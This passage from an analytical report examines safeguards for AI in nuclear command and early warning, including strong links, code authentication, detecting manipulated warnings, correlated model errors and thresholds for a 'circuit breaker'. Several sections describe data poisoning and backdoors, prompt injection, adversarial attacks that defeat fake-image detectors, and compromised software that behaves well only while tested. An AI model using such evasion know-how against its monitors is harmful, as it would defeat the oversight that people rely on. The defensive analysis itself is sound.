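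The two-person rule requires each officer to understand the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so replacing one of them with software would weaken it. The software might check codes perfectly, but it would not add a second human judgement, and an attacker who controlled it would need to corrupt only one person. The rule would also lose much of its value if both officers relied on the same AI to validate messages.

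Strong links came out of a series of accidents. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. An engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory that did much of the weapons' safety engineering, later wrote that three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed or operated during the fall, leaving one low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that sensors alone could not solve the problem because an accidental drop and a deliberate one create essentially the same environment. The bomb therefore needed a separate signal that a person intended it to explode.

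A strong link is a switch in the barrier around the parts a weapon needs to detonate. It opens only after receiving a particular sequence of events, called the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares this sequence to a maze with no way back. At each step the switch receives one of two kinds of event, A or B. A correct event moves it forward one place, and a wrong one locks it in a safe condition. A sequence of 24 steps has 2²⁴ possible patterns, about 16.8 million, and a random source of pulses gets only one attempt at matching the right one.

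Accidents don't produce random signals, however. A damaged cable may send the same pulse over and over, or alternate between two. Engineers therefore choose patterns that these repetitive signals are even less likely to match than random ones would be.

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, modern weapons need two independent strong links. One responds to a signal of human intent, which the weapon cannot store and a person must enter. The other responds to the path of a real flight, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and return. The backup is a weak link, a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that engineers design to fail in a fire or crash before the strong links do. The design must keep the chance of a nuclear detonation below one in a million in any credible accident.

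If each strong link fails less than once in a thousand accidents, two together fail less than once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Sandia National Laboratories therefore calls for layers with independent causes of failure, and for outside assessors with their own funding and managers. A circuit breaker with two checks built on the same language model would not meet that standard, because one misleading input could cause both to fail.

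The strong link also suits AI because it does not require engineers to predict how every component will behave. Donnell argues that nobody can "test in" safety, because no number of destructive tests could cover every accident. Tests of a large AI model likewise cannot cover every situation it might meet. Spray and Cooper avoid the need for such tests in most of the weapon. The wiring that carries the unique signal can behave unpredictably in a crash as long as it never stores the pattern and passes on only one event at a time. The equivalent rule for NC3 would be that no AI system may hold, assemble or relay anything that opens a lock. Engineers could then keep the lock safe without having to explain the model's odd behaviour.

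The comparison has a limit. The strong link is meant to protect against accidents such as fires, so the pattern of its unique signal is usually unclassified, and a capable AI agent, or a person using one, could look it up. The weapon depends on secret codes and guarded equipment to stop a deliberate attempt to set it off.

| Safeguard | How it stops a false command | What happens if a deceived president orders a launch |
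|---|---|---|
| Air gap or one-way link | The AI has no route to the launch equipment | People carry the false warning across by screen and telephone |
| Permissive action link | The command lacks the right code | The authorised crew receive the code |
| Two-person rule | A second person can refuse to take part | Both people find the order authentic and carry it out |
| Strong link | Stray or faulty pulses do not match the pattern | The crew enter the signal of intent, and the flight supplies the other |

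All of these devices would be working correctly in the cases in the right-hand column. One of the Pentagon's safety standards forbids deliberately arming or launching nuclear weapons except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority", and a president who has seen a false warning is still a competent authority. This is a harder version of the Goldsboro problem. A false warning can look exactly like a true one, just as the accidental drop looked like an attack. Engineers solved the earlier problem by requiring proof of human intent, but that would not stop a deceived president, who does intend to launch.

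### Proving that an order is genuine

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) uses nuclear safeguards as a model for conventional forces that rely heavily on AI. Today an illegal or reckless order has to pass through many people who can question, delay or refuse it. If obedient machines replace them, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system might need to capture only a few points at the top to control much of the force. Torges sorts nuclear states' remedies into three groups: integrity of command, which ensures that forces act only on genuine orders; containment, which limits how much of the force one compromised point can reach; and soundness of command, which checks the orders of the people in charge.

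Integrity depends first on secrets. A launch crew's sealed code works because nobody else has seen it. For digital messages, the sender and receiver can share a secret key and use it to calculate a short tag that would change if anyone altered the message. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with a public one, so the two ends don't need to share a secret in advance. Signatures are secure only if a mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number, is too hard to solve. Anyone who found a quick solution could forge the sender's signature without stealing a key. With either method, the message also needs a timestamp or serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine order and send it again.

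Assumptions of this kind can fail. A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers behind many digital signatures, so in August 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for algorithms meant to resist such a machine. The National Security Agency has set a timetable for moving U.S. national security systems to such algorithms.

The algorithms that protect American nuclear messages are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much this change affects them. An attacker who could forge a signature would still need access to the right network and any physical codes the crew expect.

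Any cryptographic algorithm might fail, even a new one. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method of agreeing on secret keys designed to resist quantum computers, while NIST was still considering it as a standard. Designers should therefore build NC3 so that its operators can replace an algorithm quickly. That won't be easy in a network with more than 200 separate programmes, many of them old. Hays notes that the move from analogue to digital equipment is also creating new vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

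The Federation of American Scientists' workshop listed verifying identities and signals among the possible uses of AI. According to Hays, the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities, but the wording does not forbid using AI in validation. Under a cautious reading, software could look for signs of intrusion, but fixed codes and people would still authenticate orders, because a model gives only a probability where a code either matches or doesn't.

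### Containment and the conventional forces next door

Nuclear forces already have some containment because separate submarines, silos and air bases each control part of the arsenal. A corrupted crew could misuse only the weapons within its reach. Torges adds that containment requires avoiding a weakness that every part shares, and software used across all of them can easily become such a weakness.

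Plans to join conventional and nuclear networks make this separation harder to maintain. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and forces across all the military services. Connecting the networks adds routes, which makes it more likely that a genuine order will get through a damaged network. But an air gap around nuclear launch gives less protection if other parts of NC3 share computers and data with systems that run a conventional war.

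Kimball warns that if an enemy attacks a network to disrupt conventional operations, the victim might conclude that its nuclear forces were the target. Kimball also warns that a wrong setting in software meant mainly for conventional weapons might affect nuclear ones. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the possibility that AI models or their analyses could move between connected systems because people find new uses for them. Even without becoming an autonomous agent, a targeting assistant could influence a nuclear assessment if somebody copied its output into the wrong briefing.

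One compromise would be to send orders over shared communication lines but keep the computers that create, check and act on them separate. The orders would be sealed, so the shared network could delay or lose them but not create them. Warning assessments need stricter treatment than orders, because authenticating a report confirms where it came from but not whether an AI model upstream got the facts right.

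Separation also applies to conventional weapons that might threaten a rival's nuclear forces, including the loitering autonomous weapons that Kimball warns about. A list of forbidden targets is simple to enforce for fixed sites such as missile fields, early-warning radars and nuclear command posts, because targeting software can reject any target inside specified coordinates.

Mobile launchers and submarines are much harder to protect this way. The software would have to recognise a nuclear launcher to leave it alone, and might mistake one for a conventional launcher that looks nearly the same. The safeguard would therefore depend on a detector, with false alarms and misses. Cyber weapons present a similar problem when an attacker cannot tell whether a communication line also carries nuclear warnings.

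Commanders may object to the fixed list too, since a radar that warns of nuclear missiles may also guide air defences against their aircraft. A rule could allow an attack on such a radar after separate approval from someone much more senior who knows that it has a nuclear role. Ordinary approval by a human operator offers less protection. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that AI recommendations can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a person remains formally in control.

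### Why leaders resist checks on themselves

Soundness of command is the only one of Torges's groups that addresses a genuine but mistaken order. It can require more than one party to agree before the force acts, or allow subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. But soundness limits commanders' own freedom, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it.

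American nuclear policy fits this account. The President alone can order a launch, and nobody else can veto it. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to prevent a president from using nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war, but none has become law. Part of the resistance comes from concern about deterrence rather than personal power. If a launch required two officials to agree, an enemy might attack hoping that they would disagree or that one would be unreachable.

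The history of permissive action links suggests that people may accept a limit on their freedom if they get something useful in return. These locks on nuclear weapons protected the President's control, but the American military resisted them for a long time because they reduced the freedom of officers in the field. Officers came to accept them partly because locked weapons could be spread out in a crisis with less risk of losing control over them.

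A circuit breaker could offer leaders a similar exchange. It would test the information behind a decision but leave the decision to the President, who might value the protection against being deceived. How much a president would have to give up depends on the design. A breaker that marks an AI assessment as suspect and shows the underlying sensor readings takes very little away from the President. One that withholds the whole warning until other officials have examined it gives those officials power over what the President knows, and a president would have good reason to refuse that design.

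Adding a second decision-maker would not be enough. That person also needs evidence that did not pass through the same software, and enough time to read it. If both people read the same AI-written assessment, they will probably make the same mistake. For example, a legal adviser who believes missiles are in the air may well judge retaliation lawful.

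## Detecting manipulated warning data and AI advice

Air gaps, coded locks and authenticated orders cannot help a president who believes a false warning, so a circuit breaker for that case has to examine the warning itself. Because nobody in the command centre yet knows whether missiles are on their way, it can only check for signs that often accompany bad information, such as two sensors that disagree, an image unlike any in the software's training data, or a file whose digital signature does not match. It may miss a false warning that shows none of these signs, whether the cause is an honest mistake or a skilled enemy, who will try to avoid leaving any.

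### Where an enemy could interfere

The most direct way to manipulate warning data is to falsify a sensor's input. An enemy can change what the sensor observes, for example with decoys or jamming, or alter the readings on their way to the command centre. Machine-learning software is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, in ways a person might not notice, to make a model give the wrong answer.

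An attacker can poison a model by slipping false or mislabelled examples into its training data. The model may then behave normally in every test and fail only when a particular pattern appears. This hidden weakness is called a backdoor. An enemy can do similar damage by altering the software itself, perhaps through a supplier or an update.

An enemy can also manipulate language models through the text they read. A model that summarises foreign news or intercepted messages receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction planted in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Forged video, audio and written orders can mislead people directly, even those who use no AI.

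A breaker that checks incoming data can catch only some kinds of manipulation. A forged image may carry traces of the forgery. But if an enemy has poisoned the model, the incoming data are genuine and the fault is in the software that interprets them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that large models are opaque enough for such attacks to spread unnoticed. An enemy could also take over the breaker's own software and choose when it trips.

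### Comparing two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology, which compares infrared and radar detections, is the oldest available check and probably still the best. It shows whether the two agree or disagree, but gives no result where only one kind of sensor covers the area. To fake an attack, an enemy would have to produce both engine heat and a radar echo at matching places and times. A second infrared satellite is a weaker check, because reflected sunlight could fool both satellites.

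In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Peter Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 instruction on missile warning that US Strategic Command released with parts blacked out. (Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute and is not the former Pentagon adviser Peter Hays.) The instruction may no longer be in force, but it shows that infrared and radar data could not be compared everywhere. It graded infrared and radar coverage separately, and a system earned the top grade, green, by covering at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. A system graded green could therefore leave up to a quarter of that area without a check on the other system's data. The instruction also stated that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

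AI can weaken the comparison between sensors while appearing to improve it. If data-fusion software combines a strong infrared reading and a faint radar reading into a single score of 90 per cent, officers who see only that score cannot tell that nearly all of it came from one sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe this risk in Chinese military research, which favours fused assessments because they are fast and tolerate noise in any one sensor. They judge, with low confidence because of secrecy, that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, although it has built both kinds of sensor. Russia may have had a different problem. According to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), it could not reliably confirm a launch with both satellites and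 radar.

As a possible remedy, Richter and Tom mention using separate algorithms to produce an assessment for each type of sensor. A circuit breaker could compare those assessments before any software merged them. Officers could still use the fused picture to track missiles, but they would not count it as confirmation.

### Inputs the AI has not seen before

Software can also test whether an input resembles a model's training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. One version takes the list of numbers that the model uses internally to represent a new image and measures its distance from those of the nearest training images. If the distance exceeds a preset limit, the test flags the image as unfamiliar. Such a test would be valuable because military AI can degrade quickly outside its training conditions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs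 Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that these failures can be hard to detect.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy and Air Force tried the method on radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained models on simulated images with heavy added noise and set the limit so that only about 1 per cent of similar images would exceed it. The test flagged every image of pure noise and every ordinary photograph. But it also flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the simulated images without the added noise, depending on the model, even though the models still classified them well. It flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of the real radar images, on which the models were less accurate. A breaker that relied on this test would often trip on unfamiliar images that the model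 had classified correctly, and would let through some that it had misread.

Little work has addressed the problem outside such experiments. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) says that remote sensing, which includes satellite imagery, has received relatively little attention.

A test for unfamiliar inputs might also flag a real nuclear attack, the event the warning system exists to report, because there has never been a large one to train on. Test flights and space launches do not show hundreds of nuclear missiles arriving with decoys and jamming. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative study based on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers would need synthetic data. One of the experts urged great care in validating it.

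In the radar experiment, models trained on plain simulated images correctly identified only 11 to 26 per cent of real ones. Adding noise during training raised this to between 73 and 92 per cent, but Rainey and colleagues found the right amount of noise by testing different levels on real images. Engineers who simulate a nuclear attack cannot adjust the noise this way because they have no real attack to test against.

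### Fake images and informed attackers

Forged satellite photographs could mislead the analysts who judge whether an enemy is preparing to strike. A detector scores how likely an image is to be fake, and its operators choose the score at which it raises an alarm. No government has published results from testing these detectors in a real nuclear warning system, so the evidence comes from tests on public image collections.

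Early results were good. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reported 95.1 per cent accuracy on satellite images, but the fakes in its test came from the same older image generators as those in its training data. In a harder test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (*GDD*, 2026) trained each of five detectors on one set of real and fake images, then tried it on real images from new sources and fakes from new generators. In the table, a false alarm is a real image that the detector called fake.

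| Detector | False alarms, familiar data | Fakes caught, familiar data | False alarms, new sources | Fakes caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 1% | 99% | 18% | 79% |
| DINOv3-sup | 1% | 99% | 7% | 72% |
| SimLBR | 7% | 95% | 21% | 78% |
| Co-Spy | 10% | 100% | 46% | 83% |
| UnivFD | 45% | 75% | 32% | 72% |

The rise in false alarms is as much of a problem for a breaker as the fall in detection. Real images vary with the sensor and the processing, so if a government launched a better satellite, its detector might label many of the new pictures fake. More training data would not necessarily solve this. Every detector performed better on unfamiliar collections after training on the Oak Ridge images than after training on a set about 50 times larger but less varied.

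The people who made those fakes were not trying to beat a particular detector. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), researchers who knew a detector's inner workings made small changes to the images, which cut its accuracy from 99.8 to 44.7 per cent. The published figures imply that the detector then accepted about 93 per cent of the AI-made images as real.

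Other studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the detector found every real image more suspicious than every fake. In *RAID* (2025), researchers who attacked seven detectors with full knowledge of each one lowered AUROC to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.05 or less for the other two.

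Keeping the detector secret would help only partly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites earlier work by Carlini and Farid, who cut a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22 without access to it by developing their attack on a substitute. *RAID* found that attacks carry over mainly between detectors with related designs, so a second detector of a different design offers some protection.

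All these attackers controlled the image file. A forger who posts a picture online has that control, but someone who wanted to alter an encrypted satellite feed would first have to break into it. The results therefore apply more to open-source intelligence than to the warning satellites. They do fit a prediction, which Shaw and colleagues attribute to Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, that AI will make false data easier to insert into an adversary's systems than to detect.

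### When several models make the same mistake

Another option is to give the same data to several separately built models and trip the breaker when they disagree. Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule" for early warning, in which different models vote, so that one model's hallucination or bias does not decide the result. This method works only if the models fail on different cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

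p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the models accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims. With independent errors, both would accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, the figure is 2.2 per cent, more than four times as high.

That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families in one of their tests on 15 models. But mixing families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and in another test the share rose slightly.

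Adding more models does not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. For k models with an average error correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The measured correlation of 0.39 reduces nine votes to about 2.2, and at that correlation no number of models could raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

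Kohli's panel included older models, such as GPT-4o, but newer models also fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from their pairwise correlations. No vote among them could have recovered those answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

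AI models probably make similar errors partly because they share training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, and that similar human feedback and architectures also made them more alike. Warning models would share an even narrower source if they all learned from the same simulated attacks, and any mistake in the simulation could pass to all of them.

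Disagreement between models is a reasonable ground for tripping a breaker, but their agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Agreement between infrared and radar sensors is stronger evidence because they rely on different physics, not just on software from different suppliers.

### Signatures, test signals and simple rules

A sensor can attach a digital signature to each reading, which lets the receiving computer detect any later change. But a sensor that has observed a decoy, or that an enemy controls, will send false readings with valid signatures. Much intelligence also comes from unsigned sources, such as broadcasts and social media.

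Signed records could also protect training data. Shaw and colleagues suggest using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed, to verify which data trained a model. If investigators later found a poisoned example, they could trace the models trained on it. They could not use the ledger to detect data that was already false when it was recorded.

Known test signals check the equipment rather than the incoming data. An operator inserts a simulated missile track or a known fake image at an unpredictable moment and checks whether the system responds correctly. This can reveal a dead sensor or a deteriorated model. It will miss a backdoor that responds only to the enemy's chosen pattern, and compromised software might detect a test and behave correctly until it ends, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. Test signals can also cause false alarms.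 In November 1979, training exercise data appeared on live American warning displays as a large Soviet attack. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes describes, voice reports in a drill begin with the word "exercise" spoken three times.

A simple rule-based check could run beside the AI, accepting or rejecting each reported track by testing it against fixed limits on speed, altitude and path. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes related proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. Engineers can read every line of a fixed rule, and it does not inherit errors from a model's training data. A rule-based check might have caught the false alarm of June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused American displays to show attacks of constantly changing size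 although the sensors had detected nothing. However, a new kind of weapon may fall outside the limits and be rejected, and an enemy who knows the limits can fake a track that stays within them.

The 2011 instruction also contains something close to a manual circuit breaker. If a system fault was producing false reports, the crews who warned American forces abroad of missile attacks were to "disable the dissemination systems" if necessary, until someone fixed it. This applied to regional warning, where commanders accepted more false reports in return for faster warnings.

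### Analysis that is plausible and wrong

None of these methods would reliably have caught the false report about the Chinese ship. The chatbot had drawn on real intelligence, so signatures on its sources would have been valid. The report looked like any other intelligence report, so a test for unfamiliar inputs would have found little unusual. A detector of AI-written text might have shown that a machine drafted it, but many machine-drafted reports are correct. The error was in the inference about the ship's cargo, and software could have recognised it only by making a better inference.

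Contradictory answers can reveal some of the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately. In a warning centre, the claims might be that a missile unit has left its garrison and that it is still there. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both, the breaker can detect a shared error without information about the unit's location. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are as consistent as correct ones. Well-trained models rarely contradict themselves, so the check misses most of their errors.

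The same researchers trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar data and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new data, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Software can catch some fabrications by checking whether a cited source contains the statement attributed to it. A person with access to the original evidence needs to judge whether the conclusion follows from the source.

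### Setting off the breaker on purpose

An enemy who cannot get false data past a breaker may still be able to trip it. A trip shortly before a real attack could delay the defender by several minutes or remove a tool the staff depend on. Shaw and colleagues report their experts' related concern that an adversary might try to undermine a president's confidence in reports of a real attack. A deliberate trip would do this through a safeguard the defender trusts.

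*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) sorts the effects of its attack on software that detects objects in radar images into three kinds: targets that vanish, real targets reported with low confidence, and large numbers of spurious detections. Vanished targets could cause the system to miss an attack. Low confidence or many spurious detections could trip a breaker that monitors the quality of the AI's output, even though the radar is working.

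Adding more checks makes it easier for an enemy to trip the breaker falsely. If any one of five checks can trip it, the enemy needs to disturb only the weakest. A check for disagreement between models is especially vulnerable, because corrupting one model is enough to trigger it. Requiring several checks to fail together would make false trips rarer but let more bad information through. The balance depends on where the government sets the threshold.

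Even dual phenomenology could work to an attacker's advantage. Suppose an enemy jams or destroys a radar and then launches missiles through the gap. When the satellites detect the launch, a badly designed breaker would treat the missing radar confirmation as a contradiction. The breaker should count the lack of a radar detection as evidence against an attack only if the radar is working, and treat a radar outage as no evidence either way. It also has to allow for the minutes when a real missile is visible to the satellites but still below the radar's horizon.

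Designers can limit what an enemy gains from tripping the breaker. The breaker could disconnect one suspect source rather than the whole warning system, and show the officers which check failed and why. Repeated false trips would still do harm, because tired staff might start to ignore them or raise the threshold until the breaker rarely tripped. Staff could treat a cluster of unexplained trips as possible enemy interference and investigate it. But a bad software update could cause the same pattern, so the trips should not count as evidence that missiles are coming.

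## Setting the threshold at which the breaker trips

A breaker's designers must decide in advance how much evidence of error or tampering should trip it. They cannot choose this threshold from probability theory alone, because the choice depends on how much harm false and missed trips would do, but they can use the theory to work out what a given threshold implies. The real error rates are not public, so the worked examples use illustrative numbers.

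### Why most trips would be false

Suppose that an enemy manipulates 1 warning in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of manipulated warnings but also flags 1 per cent of sound ones. Of a million warnings, 100 would be manipulated, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 sound warnings. The breaker would trip 10,094 times, and 99 per cent of those trips would be false.

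The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common a fault is with how well a test detects it. If M is a manipulated warning and T is a trip,

P(M | T) = P(T | M)P(M) / [P(T | M)P(M) + P(T | not M)P(not M)].

In this example, that is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.9 per cent. Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error, as the table shows for three invented settings of one detector.

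| Illustrative setting | Manipulated warnings caught, out of 100 | Missed trips | False trips per million warnings | Share of trips that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 99.8% |
| Middle threshold | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | 100 | 62.5% |

At the middle setting, the breaker trips falsely about 105 times for every correct trip. It may still be worth having if letting a manipulated warning through would do more than 105 times as much harm as a false trip. This condition is easy to meet if a trip only labels an assessment as suspect and puts the raw sensor readings beside it, because a false trip then takes a few seconds of attention. It is much harder to meet if a trip removes the assessment altogether. A government could therefore set a low threshold for labelling an assessment and a much higher one for removing it.

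A false trip does the most harm during a real attack, when its probability may be well above 1 per cent because the detector's inputs would be unlike those it normally receives. Designers would need to measure the false-trip rate on simulated attacks separately from the rate on normal days.

### What the American counts show

The best public figures on warning errors are more than forty years old. They come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives them year by year. Duty officers held a missile display conference to check a reading. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference. The last step was a missile attack conference, which would include the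 President.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Officers examined 999 possible threats in seven years and escalated six of them to the next level. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) wrote that they knew of no American missile attack conference ever being held.

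Most of these events were not false alarms in the everyday sense. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the routine conferences followed either a real physical event or a change to the sensors. Marsh attributes the rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so part of the increase came from moving the threshold. Even among the six serious cases, what counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. Marsh counts all six, but the senators record that one, in March 1980, followed the real launch of four Soviet missiles in a training exercise.

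Errors by AI would most resemble cases in which NORAD's computers or communications equipment transmitted false information. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. The senators also said that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant readings, and that finding this balance was "a continuing problem".

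As a rough estimate, a breaker that screened all 3,549 display conferences in 1983 and flagged 1 per cent of the sound readings would have tripped falsely about 35 times, or once every ten days. At the illustrative rate of 1 manipulated warning in 10,000, one would have appeared about every three years. Staff could probably tolerate a warning label every ten days, but not the loss of part of the system that often. The workload today could be very different, and according to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

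### One alarm or two

Bayes' rule also shows how much officers should trust an alarm. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. An alarm is then 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001). Multiplying the original odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, raises the chance of a real attack to only about 0.1 per cent.

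A second alarm, from an independent sensor with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by 990 again and brings the probability of a real attack to about 49.5 per cent. The officers would therefore have roughly an even chance of facing a real attack, even though each sensor is right 99.9 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

Two alarms are much less reliable evidence of an attack if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose the second sensor, or the software that interprets it, also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where the first one does. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a real attack by only 9.9, which brings the probability to about 1 per cent. The officers would see the same two alarms whether or not the sensors shared a weakness. A breaker could help by recording which software processed each reading and counting two alarms from the same model as one.

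Marsh calculated how much independent sensors reduce the risk from false alarms in the American system. If a president were willing to launch on one kind of sensor, a false alarm that might lead to war would occur about once a year. If both infrared and radar had to indicate an attack, that danger would require two false alarms within 27 minutes of each other. With one false alarm a year at random times, this would happen about once in 19,467 years. But if one false alarm in ten had a cause that affected both sensors, both would give a false alarm together about once a decade. Shared AI software could be such a cause, though nobody has published a rate for it.

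Officers cannot replace this reasoning with a confidence score on a screen. In October 1960 the American warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, which its designers had not considered (Borning, 1987, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*).

### When to hold

A probability of attack does not by itself tell a president what to do. Let P be the probability that the attack is real, Lf the loss from launching on a false warning and Lh the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − P)Lf, because it is a mistake only if the warning is false. Holding has an expected loss of P × Lh. Holding is therefore better as long as

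P < Lf / (Lf + Lh).

Lh covers only the damage that waiting adds, mainly the loss of weapons and communications that the enemy destroys before anyone can use them. It excludes damage from missiles already in flight, which will arrive whether or not the President launches. Lf includes the war that a mistaken launch would start, so for most countries it should be much larger than Lh.

A survivable force lowers Lh. Suppose Lf is 100 in arbitrary units. A country that keeps all its missiles in vulnerable silos might put Lh at 100 as well, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent. Two independent alarms would raise the probability of a real attack to 49.5 per cent, just below that threshold. A country with submarines that could retaliate days later might put Lh at 5. It should not launch until the probability reached 95 per cent, and it could let a breaker interrupt a warning with much less fear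 of the consequences.

The United States may be closer to the second case. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises a Cold War analysis which concluded that a Soviet attack might have delayed massive American retaliation but could not have prevented it, because submarines, bombers, missiles and airborne command posts would not all have been lost. However, today's command network has vulnerabilities that planners in the 1980s did not have to consider.

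Ellsberg made a comparison of this kind in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a RAND Corporation paper that modelled each superpower as choosing between striking and waiting according to how likely it thought the other was to strike. The simple rule treats the decision as a single choice, but a president can usually wait a minute and choose again. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* studies a similar problem, in which an analyst must alert a leader now or wait for more signals. Early in a missile's flight, waiting another minute does little harm and may bring a radar reading. Lh rises sharply only near the last moment when the silo missiles could still launch before being hit.

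The threshold should also depend on the action. Sending bomber crews to start their engines is easy to reverse, so Lf is small and weak evidence may be enough. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to do this on any indication of a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater report that after that month's false alarms, under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. If commanders needed a second source before starting engines, they should require at least that for an AI assessment that might lead to a launch.

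### A yearly limit on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a limit on the risk from the whole command system, whatever safeguards it contains. They take the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a reactor should have an accident with a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The commission illustrates limits that don't prescribe a method with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip cord or automatic device.

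Saltini and Pan's example for nuclear weapons is ten times stricter, with the risk of an accidental launch to stay below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They argue that such a target would suit countries that use AI in different ways and would not go out of date with each new model. A promise to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

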